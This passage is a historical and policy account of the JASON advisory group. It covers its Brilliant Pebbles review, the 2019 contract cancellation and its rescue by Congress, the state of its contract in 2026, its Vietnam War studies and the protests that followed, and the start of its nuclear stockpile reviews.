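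Judd later told Donald Baucom, the missile defense agency's historian, that the phrase about show-stoppers was a categorical endorsement that the press could not twist. The phrase was the convenient part of the report, and a reader who saw only that part would not have learned about the three problems that came with it.

The program ended four years later, though not because of JASON. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned space-based interceptors, and leading Senate Democrats wanted to keep the treaty. In 1991 Congress left Brilliant Pebbles out of its initial plan for a national defense. Two test flights failed, in 1990 and 1992. Congress then cut funding for space-based interceptors, the Clinton administration cut it further, and the Pentagon ordered all work to stop on December 1, 1993. In a 1994 audit, the Pentagon's inspector general blamed constraints imposed by Congress and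 put the cost at nearly $1.1 billion.

Congress had also obtained its own technical advice. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits programs for Congress, to examine the claims for Brilliant Pebbles. GAO reported in March 1992 that estimates of the system's effectiveness came from computer simulations that relied on many unproven assumptions. Nunn attacked the program's spending at a hearing two weeks later, and Baucom thinks the review may have contributed to his hostility. GAO had an advantage over JASON because it worked for Congress and could publish. Four of the six countermeasures that JASON had listed as needing more study were classified.

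If JASON's review had any effect, it probably helped the program survive a little longer. That effect is uncertain because the review was one of five evaluations that Monahan had planned for 1989. The Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's main appointed board of scientific advisers, also found no fundamental flaws. Its panel had met with the Jasons during their reviews, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

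An outsider could easily give JASON too much credit for the Pentagon's "red/blue" exercise that year, in which one team tried to defeat a weapon and another tried to save it. Monahan had described plans for the exercise in a letter in May, before the Jasons started work. JASON's report called for a full red/blue study, and the Pentagon held its exercise in two phases that ended in October. Without the letter, the sponsor would seem to have promptly followed JASON's recommendation. Dated planning documents like that letter are the best way to tell whether advice changed a decision or merely came before it.

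### Is the secrecy worth it?

The best reason for secrecy is that it lets Jasons examine real weapons and satellites. They have this access because they hold clearances and don't publish what they learn. Scientists who insisted on publishing everything would have to rely on rumors and press releases, and would often be wrong.

The argument that secrecy keeps advice candid is weaker, at least as it applies to the Jasons themselves. In 2008 intelligence officials asked them whether high-frequency gravitational waves might threaten national security. JASON replied in an unclassified report that the proposed applications were "fundamentally wrong." Professors with secure jobs can evidently be blunt in public. The officials do need privacy, because they have to show the Jasons what is going wrong in their programs.

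But a secret report can go uncorrected for years. Historians had to wait 35 years to read JASON's 1967 study of nuclear weapons in Vietnam. The members who review a draft have usually heard the same briefings as the members who wrote it, so they are likely to miss anything the briefings left out. The Federation of American Scientists, which admires JASON's independence, noted in 2020 that independence did not guarantee the group would be right.

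Secrecy seems justified when publication would reveal how a weapon works or how to defeat it. It is much harder to justify keeping a crop survey secret, or withholding the Havana report from the National Academies panel, which was also studying the same patients for the State Department. A redacted copy, or a few panel members with clearances, would have let the two groups check each other's reasoning while the department was still deciding what to believe.

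## How JASON is paid for, and the attempt to end its contract in 2019

A sponsor can withhold a JASON report it dislikes, but the office that holds the umbrella contract can stop every agency's studies at once, as a Pentagon office nearly did in 2019.

### One contract for every agency

The Pentagon signs the umbrella contract with the organization that manages JASON, now MITRE and previously IDA and then the Stanford Research Institute. An agency such as the Census Bureau pays for each study through its own task order under that contract, so no agency can order a new study this way if the contract ends. A separate order pays for the management that all the studies share, and nobody would run the summer session without it.

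MITRE has little power to protect JASON, and little reason to try. It earns nearly all its money by running federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) for the government, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019). JASON is a small part of its business, so JASON's closure would hurt MITRE much less than a quarrel with the Pentagon could.

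JASON cost taxpayers about $7 million a year in 2019 and produced 12 to 15 reports, according to *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, an article from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. That comes to roughly half a million dollars a report. The scientists' fees were the smaller part of this. At the reported rate of $1,200 a day, 60 members working the full six weeks, or 30 days, would have earned about $2.2 million in all, and many members don't stay that long. Most of the rest presumably went on administration, travel and security, and much of that cost doesn't depend on how many reports the Jasons write.

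An extra study can therefore be very cheap once someone else has paid the overhead. Peter Zimmerman, a former arms-control official at the State Department, said he had spent $20,000 on a JASON review of the "hafnium bomb," a proposed weapon the size of a hand grenade with the power of a small atomic bomb. The Jasons found fatal flaws in the idea, and Congress soon ended the program, which Zimmerman thought saved at least tens of millions of dollars. He was not a neutral judge of the review's value, since he had commissioned it, and Congress may have had other reasons for ending the program.

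### The spring of 2019

JASON's five-year contract ran until March 31, 2019. In November 2018 the Office of the Secretary of Defense started a competition for another five-year contract with essentially the same structure, according to the official who explained the system to Aftergood. The office planned to announce the winner in mid-March.

On March 28 it told MITRE instead that it was canceling the competition. It wrote that the "requirement has changed," according to the Star Tribune. The Pentagon now wanted only one study, on electronic warfare, which includes jamming an enemy's radar and radio. The umbrella contract had three days left. The management order ran until the end of April, so MITRE could keep the office open for another month, but other agencies had lost their means of ordering new work. Gizmodo quoted a message complaining that the Pentagon had done this even though senior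 people across the government had indicated they meant to extend the contract for a year.

The public learned of the decision on April 9. At a hearing that day, Representative Jim Cooper, a Tennessee Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on nuclear forces, asked Lisa Gordon-Hagerty whether she knew that the Pentagon had "summarily terminated" the contract. Gordon-Hagerty ran the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear warheads. She knew something was going on and had asked her staff to find out more. Her agency was trying to commission two JASON reports at the time, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program* (2019), and it was suddenly unclear whether either would go ahead. The CIA, the National Reconnaissance Office and the Department of Health and Human Services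 had also used JASON. Russell Hemley, JASON's chair, told POGO that he'd had no warning either.

A Pentagon spokesperson, Heather Babb, told Defense News that the research and engineering office needed one study rather than several, and that ending the open-ended agreement made "the most economic sense for the department." The Pentagon still wanted independent advice and might buy it from JASON one contract at a time. Other contractors could bid for those contracts, so JASON had no guarantee of getting even the study on electronic warfare. The research and engineering office, led by Under Secretary Michael Griffin, refused to answer Aftergood's questions or discuss the matter.

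On April 25, five days before the management order ran out, NNSA offered to support JASON. It said a gap in the contract could harm studies that it and other agencies needed that year. Physics World described the offer as similar to the Pentagon's old contract except in length, with eight months of support from June 1. The contract NNSA signed on June 6 was much narrower. It paid MITRE $5 million for three studies, on cybersecurity, the detection of high-altitude nuclear explosions, and the aging of plutonium pits (the metal cores of nuclear weapons). ExchangeMonitor reported that other agencies could not place orders under it.

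At least two other studies still went ahead that year, one on biological threats for the Department of Energy and the one on research security for the National Science Foundation (Federation of American Scientists, 2019). It isn't clear which contracts paid for them. Agencies that want JASON enough can evidently find another way to hire it, but this takes time. NNSA took six weeks to turn its offer into a contract, even without inviting competing bids, and signed only about a week before the Jasons usually gather in La Jolla.

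On May 3, members of Congress from both parties and both chambers wrote to the acting secretary of defense. They said that canceling the contract could damage national security by depriving several agencies of "sober and sound advice," and that JASON needed a permanent home, which could be Griffin's office, the Pentagon's acquisition and sustainment office, or NNSA. The Federation of American Scientists thought it would be pointless to force JASON on a research office that had no interest in its work. NNSA would not promise to pay for anything after the eight months, and said it was still researching how it might obtain such services in future, if it wanted them.

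### Section 222

Congress settled the question in section 222 of the defense authorization act for 2020, the yearly law that sets defense policy. The provision came from the House, and the Senate's bill had no equivalent. The final act passed by 377 votes to 48 in the House and 86 to 8 in the Senate, but the bill was huge and few members were probably thinking about JASON when they voted.

The act moved responsibility for JASON from Griffin to the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who had to maintain a contract with the group, according to *Congress Passes National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020* (Thomas, 2019), a summary for the American Institute of Physics. The department also had to tell Congress 180 days before any decision to end that contract. Separate provisions ordered two JASON studies, one on electronic warfare and one on replacing the W78 nuclear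 warhead.

Congress told the Pentagon to consult the Jasons "on an ongoing basis" about science, technology and national security, including ways to defeat what the Federation of American Scientists quotes as "existential and technologically-amplified threats." That is broad enough to cover a dangerous AI system, so JASON would probably not need a new mandate to work on alignment. But an agency would still have to request a study and pay for it.

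In U.S. Congress' *Conference report to Accompany S. 1790*, House and Senate negotiators also said they expected one agreement that could handle many studies and that other federal agencies could use. Griffin's office had abandoned that structure. A conference report explains what lawmakers intend but does not bind a department the way the text of a law does.

The 180-day rule would have given JASON's supporters half a year to respond in 2019, instead of the three days they had. But as Thomas describes it, the rule applies to a decision to terminate the contract, which may leave a gap. Although Cooper called the Pentagon's 2019 decision a termination, strictly speaking the Pentagon let one contract expire and canceled the competition for the next. An official who wanted to avoid giving notice could argue that declining to renew a contract is not terminating it. Congress would presumably object,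 but the contract might already have ended by then.

A more serious weakness appeared within a year. The law required the Pentagon to have a contract with JASON, but the department's next budget request included no money for the group. The House added $3 million to cover overhead, and the final defense authorization bill for 2021 kept it. Without that money, JASON could have had a valid contract but no staff to run it. Supporters in Congress had to notice the omission in a budget of several hundred billion dollars, and they might miss a similar one in the future.

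### Why the Pentagon did it

Saving money is a poor explanation for ending the contract if one considers the government as a whole. JASON's $7 million was about a hundred-thousandth of the Pentagon's 2019 budget of about $700 billion, and other agencies presumably paid part of the $7 million. Buying fewer studies also makes each one more expensive. NNSA paid about $1.7 million per study under its rescue contract, roughly three times the usual average. The comparison is rough, because studies vary in size and the contract had to support the whole group for eight months, but a higher price per study is what one would expect if most of the cost is overhead.

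The economic argument makes more sense from the point of view of Griffin's office, which was responsible for a contract that served much of the government but said it needed only one study itself. An under secretary might reasonably ask why his office should maintain an advisory group for the Census Bureau. But he could have charged the other agencies a larger share or offered the contract to one of them. Either would have taken a few months' notice, and nothing in the public record suggests that his office tried.

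The Pentagon also presented the decision as a change in contracting method, from one open-ended agreement to separate contracts for separate studies, but this doesn't explain why it made the change. It had spent four months preparing another umbrella contract before dropping it. Babb did not say what had changed in that time, and the official who described the process to Aftergood didn't know.

Aftergood suspected that JASON's disagreements with government policy had contributed to the cancellation. He saw it as part of a wider effort by federal agencies to limit independent advice, and he could point to the Navy, which had just abolished its research advisory committee after 73 years. Griffin's refusal to explain the decision encouraged such suspicions.

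There is little evidence, though, that politics was behind the attempt to end the contract. Nobody has publicly identified a JASON report that angered Griffin or anyone above him. The agency that rescued the group belonged to the same administration. The research office still wanted a study on electronic warfare and was willing to consider JASON for it. That would be odd if the office were trying to silence the group, although a single study on a subject of the office's choosing is much less of a threat than a dozen for other people. Hemley, who had more reason than most to be angry, declined to blame politics. A former intelligence official told Defense News that people were tempted to see "some nefarious intent" in whatever the administration did, but that this case didn't fit that explanation.

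Griffin was also reorganizing other parts of the Pentagon that year. He proposed moving the Strategic Capabilities Office, which finds new uses for existing military equipment, into DARPA, arguing that DARPA had the administrative staff to oversee it. Congress overruled him in the same law that rescued JASON. He seems to have been a new manager reorganizing the groups under him without thinking much about who else relied on them.

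It therefore seems most likely that Griffin's office was indifferent to JASON and did not value it enough to keep running a contract for everyone else. The missing budget request fits this explanation, because it came after Congress had moved JASON to a different under secretary, which suggests that the reluctance to pay went beyond Griffin. But it would fit a deliberate attempt to cut off the group's funding equally well. In their letter of May 3, lawmakers asked the Pentagon how it had handled the contract. Full answers to their questions, or the office's internal emails from that March, would be much better evidence than anything now public.

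If indifference was the cause, JASON may not have given the office much reason to care. Loren DeJonge Schulman, a former Pentagon and National Security Council official, thought that cutting off scientific expertise was a problem, but she also asked who had been ordering the studies, whether policymakers could understand them, and whether JASON was the best way to get this kind of advice. The former intelligence official had come across only one JASON study in more than ten years, and said its findings "didn't really represent reality." One disappointing study is weak evidence about the quality of JASON's work. The official's limited exposure to that work is more worrying, because intelligence is one of JASON's main markets, although the secrecy of the reports must be partly to blame.

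JASON's supporters in 2019 were mostly in Congress and at NNSA, which had a direct use for studies of plutonium. An advisory body that depends on one office for its contract needs at least one other customer that relies heavily on its work and can sign its own contract within a few weeks.

### The contract in 2026

The Pentagon put the management of JASON out to bid again in late 2020. MITRE, the only bidder, won a new umbrella contract in February 2021. Agencies may spend up to $46,980,753 through the contract, but the government committed no money when it signed. According to the award notice published by Defense Daily, the contract was for the acquisition and sustainment office, as Congress had required.

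*HQ003421D0010*, the contract's page in the HigherGov procurement database, instead lists the awarding body as the research and engineering office, which had tried to drop JASON two years earlier. The same page lists a funding office under the name of an older acquisition office, so the entry may be out of date or wrong. Its accuracy matters because section 222 was partly meant to take JASON away from an unwilling sponsor.

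The database's examples of what agencies have bought through the contract include studies of space systems, unusual kinds of sensors, resilience to cyberattack, pulsed power (the release of stored energy in very short bursts) and the aging of plutonium. AI is not among the examples, but the list is incomplete and leaves out secret work.

By the summer of 2026, the contract had nearly reached its spending ceiling. HigherGov lists two totals, $46.0 million and $52.3 million, and in different places describes each as money already committed. They differ by the $6.3 million it lists as backlog, so the lower figure is probably the money committed so far and the higher one the full value of the orders. On that reading, agencies could commit only about $1 million more before reaching the ceiling, and fully funding the orders they had already placed would exceed it. The Pentagon would have had to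 raise the ceiling or move the work to a new contract.

Agencies were also running out of time to order studies. The Pentagon had already extended the deadline from March 31 to August 27, 2026. In March it also gave MITRE a one-year management order worth up to $7,016,740, according to HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078* (2026). That is more than twice the $3 million the House had added for overhead five years earlier. Prices had risen, but the new order probably also covers more, perhaps including some of the members' fees. It runs until February 28, 2027, six months past the deadline for ordering studies. An order placed in time can ordinarily run to its own end date, so MITRE should be able to keep JASON's office open through the winter even if no agency can order new studies.

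On May 21 the Pentagon published a notice asking which organizations were interested in taking over JASON's management. Citing "the need for unbiased research," it planned to limit the competition to FFRDCs and university affiliated research centers (UARCs), which are university laboratories with long-term defense contracts. The rule would keep out ordinary defense contractors, who might otherwise manage a group that reviews their products. MITRE could still compete because it runs FFRDCs.

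The restriction leaves some conflicts of interest. FFRDCs and UARCs depend on government funding, and some work on the kinds of programs JASON examines. The manager does not write JASON's findings, but it prepares study proposals and coordinates the final reports, so it would be in an awkward position if the Jasons criticized its own laboratory. The restriction also leaves few candidates to manage JASON, a job that attracted only one bid when more organizations could compete.

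Interested organizations had until June 4 to reply, which left the Pentagon 12 weeks to choose a manager and sign a contract before August 27. The schedule was tight but possible. The previous competition had taken only a few months, and the department could extend the old contract again.

As of December 2026, it is not publicly known whether the Pentagon has awarded the follow-on contract, or to whom. A delay would have done little harm in the fall, when the Jasons are back at their universities and the summer's reports are finished. It would start to do more harm in the spring of 2027, when the management order will have expired and the Jasons and their sponsors would normally meet in Washington to agree on the next summer's questions.

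## JASON's Vietnam War studies and the protests against its members

The Jasons do paid contract work but have no say in what officials do with it. Many early members learned this from the Vietnam War. In 1966 and 1967, Jasons took part in three studies of the war: an assessment of the American bombing of North Vietnam, a design for a barrier of mines and sensors, and an analysis of using nuclear weapons. Several of the Jasons who wrote the studies hoped to restrain the war, but within a few years protesters were calling them war criminals.

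All three studies grew out of work done in the summer of 1966. The United States had been bombing North Vietnam since March 1965, in a campaign named Rolling Thunder, partly to stop the North from sending soldiers and supplies to the Viet Cong, the Communist guerrillas in the South. Early in 1966 some scientists from Harvard and MIT persuaded the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, to sponsor a study of what technology could do about the war. JASON's leaders had decided to study the same subject, and the two groups combined. Officials from the Pentagon, the CIA, the State Department and the White House briefed the 47 scientists, who then worked through the summer.

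### The bombing of North Vietnam

The scientists asked whether the bombing was reducing North Vietnam's ability to fight in the South, and whether heavier bombing would. Long extracts from their answer later appeared in the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war. *Science Against the People* (Brown, Brown and colleagues, 1972) reprinted many of these extracts. The booklet is a polemic by antiwar scientists in Berkeley, but its official documents and interviews with Jasons are useful.

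The scientists concluded that by July 1966 the bombing had had "no measurable direct effect" on North Vietnam's support for the fighting at its current level, and they thought more bombing was unlikely to do better. Much of their reasoning was about the available targets. North Vietnam was a country of subsistence farmers with little industry, its transport was primitive but easy to reroute, and most of its weapons came from abroad. The scientists also said nobody could measure whether steady damage wore down the North's will to fight, as supporters of the campaign argued it would.

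The United States was also trying to kill enemy soldiers faster than the North could replace them. Seymour Deitchman, an analyst at IDA, had just spent two years at the Pentagon organizing research for the war. In *An Insider's Account*, he recalls writing a short paper on why this strategy would fail. He pointed out that the enemy started most of the fights, and so could keep its losses low enough for recruits to replace.

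John McNaughton, one of McNamara's main advisers on the war, was unhappy with all this. According to Deitchman, McNaughton complained that the scientists had failed to prove he had a winning strategy, rather than concluding that he should rethink it.

McNamara was more receptive, and the Pentagon's historians thought the study had "a powerful and perhaps decisive influence" on his thinking. According to a memorandum in *Key Texts from Pentagon's Vietnam Study*, apparently one he wrote that October, the bombing had neither significantly affected infiltration nor cracked Hanoi's morale. The intelligence agencies agreed, according to the same memorandum, so he had more than one source for this view. Goldberger, JASON's chairman until that year, said the conclusions had been obvious at the outset.

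President Johnson kept bombing North Vietnam until 1968. Donald Glaser, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who worked on the assessment, came to see it as "a con job" in which the government used the scientists' technical skills without listening to them.

### Who designed the barrier?

The scientists also proposed an alternative to bombing to McNamara, a barrier across the routes from North to South Vietnam that became known as the McNamara Line. In a 1998 recording, Web of Stories' *Misconceptions about JASON in Vietnam*, Freeman Dyson denied that JASON was responsible for the barrier. He attributed it to "JASON East," a separate and more senior group in Massachusetts that had only borrowed JASON's administration.

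Two people who were closer to the work contradict him. Goldberger told Brown and colleagues that "the true Jason group" had worked on the barrier in Santa Barbara, California. Deitchman remembers sketching the basic scheme in one afternoon in Massachusetts with five Jasons, including Fredrik Zachariasen, George Zweig and Henry Kendall, before they all moved to Santa Barbara for the summer.

There was an eastern group, but Dyson seems to have connected it with the wrong study. Goldberger's account implies that the easterners were mainly responsible for the bombing assessment, though even that study had Jasons among its authors. Glaser was one, and Ienna and Turchetti (2023) count fifteen in *JASON in Europe*, a history of the later protests. Dyson spent the summer on the nuclear study and was recalling other people's work three decades later, so he most likely made an honest mistake.

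### How the barrier was meant to work

The Jasons planned one system against people on foot and another against trucks. To stop people on foot, aircraft would scatter small mines, known as Gravel, over the equivalent of a strip 100 kilometers long and five wide. The mined region would run along the edge of the demilitarized zone between North and South Vietnam and on into Laos. When somebody set off a mine, microphones on the ground would pick up the explosion and radio a signal to a patrol plane, which would be overhead day and night. The plane would call in strike aircraft to drop cluster bombs, which release many small bomblets over a wide area. Other planes would then replace the mines.

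The microphones would stand about a mile apart along the roads to pick up the sound of truck engines. Patrol planes would scatter mines on the roads at dusk, and the mines would later become harmless so that American ground teams could work there. Other aircraft would photograph the whole region every few days to find new roads.

The system would use 20 million Gravel mines, 10,000 cluster bombs and 1,600 acoustic sensors a month, and cost about $800 million a year. The Jasons expected the North Vietnamese to learn to sweep the mines, fool the sensors and shoot at the planes, so the Americans would have to keep improving the equipment. They also warned that even if the barrier worked perfectly, it might be some time before anyone could tell. Deitchman says they gave McNamara about a one in twenty chance of success, and that McNamara liked the idea enough to try it anyway.

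### What the Pentagon built

The military chiefs worried that the barrier would take money from their own programs, but McNamara set up a special office to build it and announced the project publicly in September 1967. By the end of that year, the part aimed at trucks was operating in Laos under the name Igloo White. Jets dropped microphones and vibration sensors, some disguised as plants. A plane relayed the signals to computers at a base in Thailand, where staff used the results to plan air strikes on targets the pilots usually didn't see.

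The full barrier never went into service. According to Panofsky, the Air Force diverted the sensors to help relieve Khe Sanh, a Marine base under siege in early 1968, and to assist the bombing campaign. Deitchman is proud of the sensors' role at Khe Sanh. The Marines' artillery officer there had heard about the plan when he visited the Jasons in Santa Barbara, so when the sensors arrived he knew how to use them to find enemy positions.

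Goldberger considered the American role in the war "completely immoral." He had hoped the barrier would replace the bombing and cut civilian casualties, and that the fighting might then shrink until newspapers reported it on page 34. Instead, the military used the barrier as a new way to find targets and kept bombing.

The Jasons had planned the minefield for a region they called "virtually unpopulated," which mattered because the sensors could not distinguish farmers from soldiers. But ground troops were soon also using the sensors as standard equipment in South Vietnam, where many more of the people walking past would have been civilians.

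Some Jasons encouraged the wider use. In 1971 General John Deane, who ran the barrier office, told Congress that the Pentagon had planned to close it but a group of its scientific advisers had argued for keeping it. The office then took on developing sensors for worldwide use. Three of the six advisers Deane named, Richard Garwin, David Caldwell and Harold Lewis, were Jasons, and Lewis was JASON's chairman. They were not acting for JASON, but their involvement makes it hard to blame the military alone for that wider use.

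### The case against nuclear weapons

Dyson said the nuclear study began when General Maxwell Taylor, an adviser to President Johnson, remarked at a cocktail party, "Wouldn't it be fun to drop a nuke once in a while." Deitchman had heard officers say that "a few nukes" would close the mountain passes into Laos, and thought McNamara might also have wanted the question examined. Dyson and three other Jasons, Robert Gomer, Steven Weinberg and Courtenay Wright, put a total of three months' work into the study.

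In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967) considered only attacks on military targets within the war zone. They first asked what would happen if only the United States used nuclear weapons. The weapons would easily destroy airfields and bridges, but enemy soldiers moved in small groups under the trees, and the Americans could seldom find them. In one exercise, an observation plane made eight flights over mock targets, including a tank company and a missile site, and its crew found none.

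A nuclear explosion could also block a jungle trail by flattening the forest. But the report noted that "a tree can only be blown down once," and its guess was that 50,000 men could reopen a substantial part of the trails in a month or two.

They then calculated whether radioactive fallout could close a border. If bombs spread fallout evenly along a front, a man who walked across it two weeks later at three miles an hour would absorb about 800 × Y/L rem (a unit of radiation dose), where Y is the yield in megatons and L is the length of the front in miles. Giving him even 40 rem, which he would hardly notice, would take one megaton for every 20 miles. The Americans would have to repeat this every two weeks, using 130 megatons a year on a front of 100 miles. People living 200 miles away would absorb 30 rem each time the wind blew toward them, or about 400 rem a year if it did so half the time.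 That could kill them, so the barrier would be more dangerous to distant civilians than to a soldier who walked across it once.

War games at RAND, the defense research organization, had made nuclear weapons look much more effective. In one game, 208 nuclear weapons killed 140,000 enemy troops in a month. The Jasons objected that the players had sent 310,000 men through the mountain passes within a few days, which no sensible enemy would do. They also objected that the games ended too soon. In a longer game, the enemy would retreat into the forest and the war would become a stalemate. The Jasons thought RAND's estimates were probably ten times too high. To keep bombing the North's supply lines with nuclear weapons, the United States would need about 3,000 a year.

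Next they asked what would happen if the Soviet Union or China gave the other side nuclear weapons. American forces were crowded into 14 large bases, which guerrillas could approach on foot or, on the coast, in small boats. A coordinated attack with about 100 weapons, each somewhat smaller than the Hiroshima bomb, would leave the American ability to fight "essentially annihilated." They thought a few scattered attacks were more likely, but expected these to cause very heavy casualties too. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Dyson later said that the United States presented much better nuclear targets than its enemies did.

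The argument is weakest on whether Moscow would have supplied the weapons. The study acknowledged that fear of a general war might stop it. But the study found so little benefit in using nuclear weapons, even if only the United States used them, that even a moderate chance of retaliation made it a bad idea.

They wrote that they wanted to avoid "political and moral judgments," though they included a short section on political consequences. Weinberg later admitted that the conclusions were pretty much what the authors had expected from the beginning. He said that, for the ethical reasons the report left out, he would not have helped write it if he had expected different conclusions.

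This doesn't make the analysis wrong. Anyone with the report can check the fallout arithmetic, and the criticism of the war games is convincing whatever its authors felt about the war. But a Pentagon reader could not have known that at least one author would have declined to take part if he had expected the opposite answer. An official who receives a unanimous report should want to know who declined to work on it and why.

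### Did the report end talk of using them?

Deitchman came close to saying that the report had an effect. When he returned to the Pentagon in the fall of 1966, he heard no more talk of nuclear weapons in Vietnam and inferred that McNamara had put a stop to it. Gordon MacDonald, a Jason and IDA's executive vice president at the time, said the report had a major effect on both McNamara and Johnson.

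The record is against the broader claim. In an interview published with Deitchman's account, Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute reminded Deitchman that on February 1, 1968, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had asked for a study of nuclear options in case Khe Sanh was about to fall. Deitchman replied that conventional firepower, guided by the barrier's sensors, had made nuclear weapons unnecessary there. If Deitchman was right, the sensors may have done as much as the report to keep the use of nuclear weapons from becoming an urgent question.

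There is also little evidence that the report persuaded anyone. Deitchman could not remember the nuclear study coming up when the scientists met McNamara, who wanted to talk about the barrier. Harold Brown, a senior Pentagon official in those years, did not remember a briefing on it. According to the report, military experts and the public already widely agreed that nuclear weapons would not be worth their political cost. The report may have strengthened that view among the few people who read it, but Dyson, who had good reason to claim it was influential, said he didn't know whether it had any effect.

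### Exposure and protest

The New York Times began publishing the Pentagon Papers on June 13, 1971, and Beacon Press published a four-volume edition in October. Readers learned what the summer study had proposed, but activists already had most of the names. The North American Congress on Latin America, a left-wing research group, had published a list of Jasons in 1970. The same year, an antiwar student organization published minutes of a 1967 JASON meeting on counterinsurgency in Thailand, at which the physicist Murray Gell-Mann had asked how more police, or "ear cutting," would affect villagers' attitudes. He was asking what researchers could find out, not recommending mutilation, but the question understandably appalled people.

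On April 24, 1972, professors, students and other protesters occupied the physics building at Columbia University, where five Jasons worked, and held it for four days. Protesters also picketed some of the professors' homes. Two of the five, Henry Foley and Malvin Ruderman, defended JASON in a full-page newspaper advertisement. Science for the People's *Hasten, Jason, Guard the Nation* (1972) contains the protesters' reply, in which they called the bombing assessment a "cold-blooded cost-benefit analysis."

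That summer the protests spread to physics meetings in Europe. In June, Gell-Mann went to the Collège de France in Paris to lecture on particle theory. French scientists questioned him about JASON, and after he replied "I am not free to answer," they drove him out. At a summer school in Corsica, Sidney Drell of Stanford refused to denounce JASON but offered to discuss it after his first lecture. The protesters rejected the offer, and the director closed the school. In September, 300 people confronted five Jasons in Trieste, Italy. One of the five, Eugene Wigner, said he was flattered by the protesters' accusations.

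American physicists were less willing to condemn their colleagues. About 60 scientists, nearly everyone at a summer school in Varenna, Italy, signed a statement against those who had helped wage the war. When activists took the statement to a large conference in the United States, only 21 of more than 700 participants signed, and Science for the People noted that most of the 21 were European.

Some of the attacks were personal. Lewis wrote that one family had received anonymous phone calls threatening to kill the children, and he refused to help the Berkeley group update its list of JASON members. The group replied that it did not advocate threats, but that comparing them with the bombing of millions of people was absurd. That is true, but it was a poor answer to his worry about the children. Elsewhere, somebody burned down MacDonald's garage, and protesters called Garwin a "baby killer."

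Dyson suffered for the nuclear report because its title was public but its contents were secret. Europeans saw his name on a study of nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia and assumed it supported using them, and he could not show them that it argued against doing so. He stayed in JASON, but others resigned, including the astrophysicist Edwin Salpeter, who told Dyson that he no longer wanted any association with the government.

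### Complicity or restraint

The protesters argued that advice makes a scientist complicit in what the government does with it. Brown and colleagues pointed out that the Jasons had criticized the bombing because it wasn't working, and had never told the Pentagon that its aims were wrong. A scientist who helps an army fight an unjust war more effectively, they argued, takes part in the injustice, whatever he privately thinks of the war. The protesters also objected to the secrecy. Jasons said they followed their own consciences, but the people whose lives depended on their work had no chance to agree to it or even hear about it.

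The Jasons replied that the government needed critics inside it as well as outside. Glaser said that "smart scientists make better weapons than dumb ones," and that weeding out bad projects helped the country. Foley and Ruderman argued that military research would go on without them. Dyson concluded from his work for Britain's Bomber Command in the Second World War that the worse a government behaved, the more he needed to talk to it.

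The barrier is the protesters' best example. The Jasons designed a weapons system hoping it would replace the bombing, but they could not make McNamara use it that way. Once he had the design, the military could use the sensors and cluster bombs wherever it liked, so the Jasons' good intentions did not protect the Vietnamese. McNamara had asked about a fence before they started, and he might have built one without them. But his enthusiasm came partly from their detailed plan, so the argument that someone else would have done it excuses them only a little.

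The charge of complicity fits the nuclear report badly. The report gave the Pentagon reasons not to use a weapon it already had, and nobody could use those reasons to develop a new way of killing people. Leaving out the ethics was probably sensible, since a general who joked about dropping nuclear bombs was more likely to listen to a warning about his own bases than to a moral argument. The members' claim that such work restrained the government is still unproven. When asked why JASON had not stopped another weapon, Goldberger called its advice "a one percent effect."

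The protesters had an alternative to JASON's way of advising. From late 1966, volunteer scientists traveled to Vietnam for the International War Crimes Tribunal, organized by the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Two of them, the physicists Jean-Pierre Vigier and Marcello Cini, studied American fragmentation bombs and concluded that their main purpose was to kill civilians. Ienna and Turchetti contrast this advocacy "from below" with JASON's advice from above. The volunteers could publish their findings, but they could not see the secret figures on infiltration and had less chance of reaching McNamara. They were hardly neutral either, since the tribunal aimed to build a case for an international trial.

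A scientist could also try to both advise the government and criticize it publicly. In an article with the physicist Hans Bethe, Garwin criticized the government's plans for missile defense, and the White House reappointed him to its science committee anyway. But in public he could use only arguments that did not depend on secrets.

The bombing assessment did depend on secrets, and the protesters' complaint about secrecy is most persuasive here. Apart from McNamara, only General Wheeler and Walt Rostow, the president's national security adviser, received copies of the summer study. The public could not read the findings until 1971. Americans elected a Congress in 1966 and a president in 1968 without knowing that the Pentagon's scientific advisers had found no measurable military effect from the bombing.

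## How JASON reviewed nuclear weapons that could not be test-fired

In the 1990s JASON took up the question of whether American nuclear weapons would still work decades after the last test explosion. People could eventually judge what the Jasons had said about bombing North Vietnam by the course of the war, but events might never show whether the weapons would still work.

In October 1992 Congress suspended nuclear testing for nine months. After that, the law allowed up to 15 tests for specific safety and reliability problems, then required all testing to stop by September 30, 1996, if other countries had also stopped. The government would then have to vouch for its weapons without test-firing them to see whether they worked.

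In a modern warhead, conventional explosives crush the hollow plutonium pit until a nuclear chain reaction starts. Gas inside the pit then undergoes fusion and *boosts* the reaction by releasing more neutrons. The energy from this first stage, the *primary*, sets off a second and usually much larger stage, the *secondary*. If the primary produces too little energy, the secondary fails completely, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report*. A primary can therefore weaken for years with little effect on the weapon until it produces too little energy to set off the secondary.

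In the spring of 1993 the weapons laboratories asked Hazel O'Leary, the new energy secretary, to approve all 15 tests. She wanted to hear from outsiders first. One of them, a Princeton physicist, described the meeting in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel, 2019). He and a retired weapons expert from Livermore doubted that the tests had a good technical justification. Sidney Drell, who later led JASON's first two reviews, wanted the tests because he thought the laboratory directors would not support a test-ban treaty without them. As von Hippel remembers it, the director of the Sandia laboratory then offered, in effect, to accept an end to testing if the laboratories got as much money as they had for testing. O'Leary decided against the tests, President Clinton agreed with her, and the stockpile stewardship program grew out of that bargain.

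### A substitute for testing, 1994

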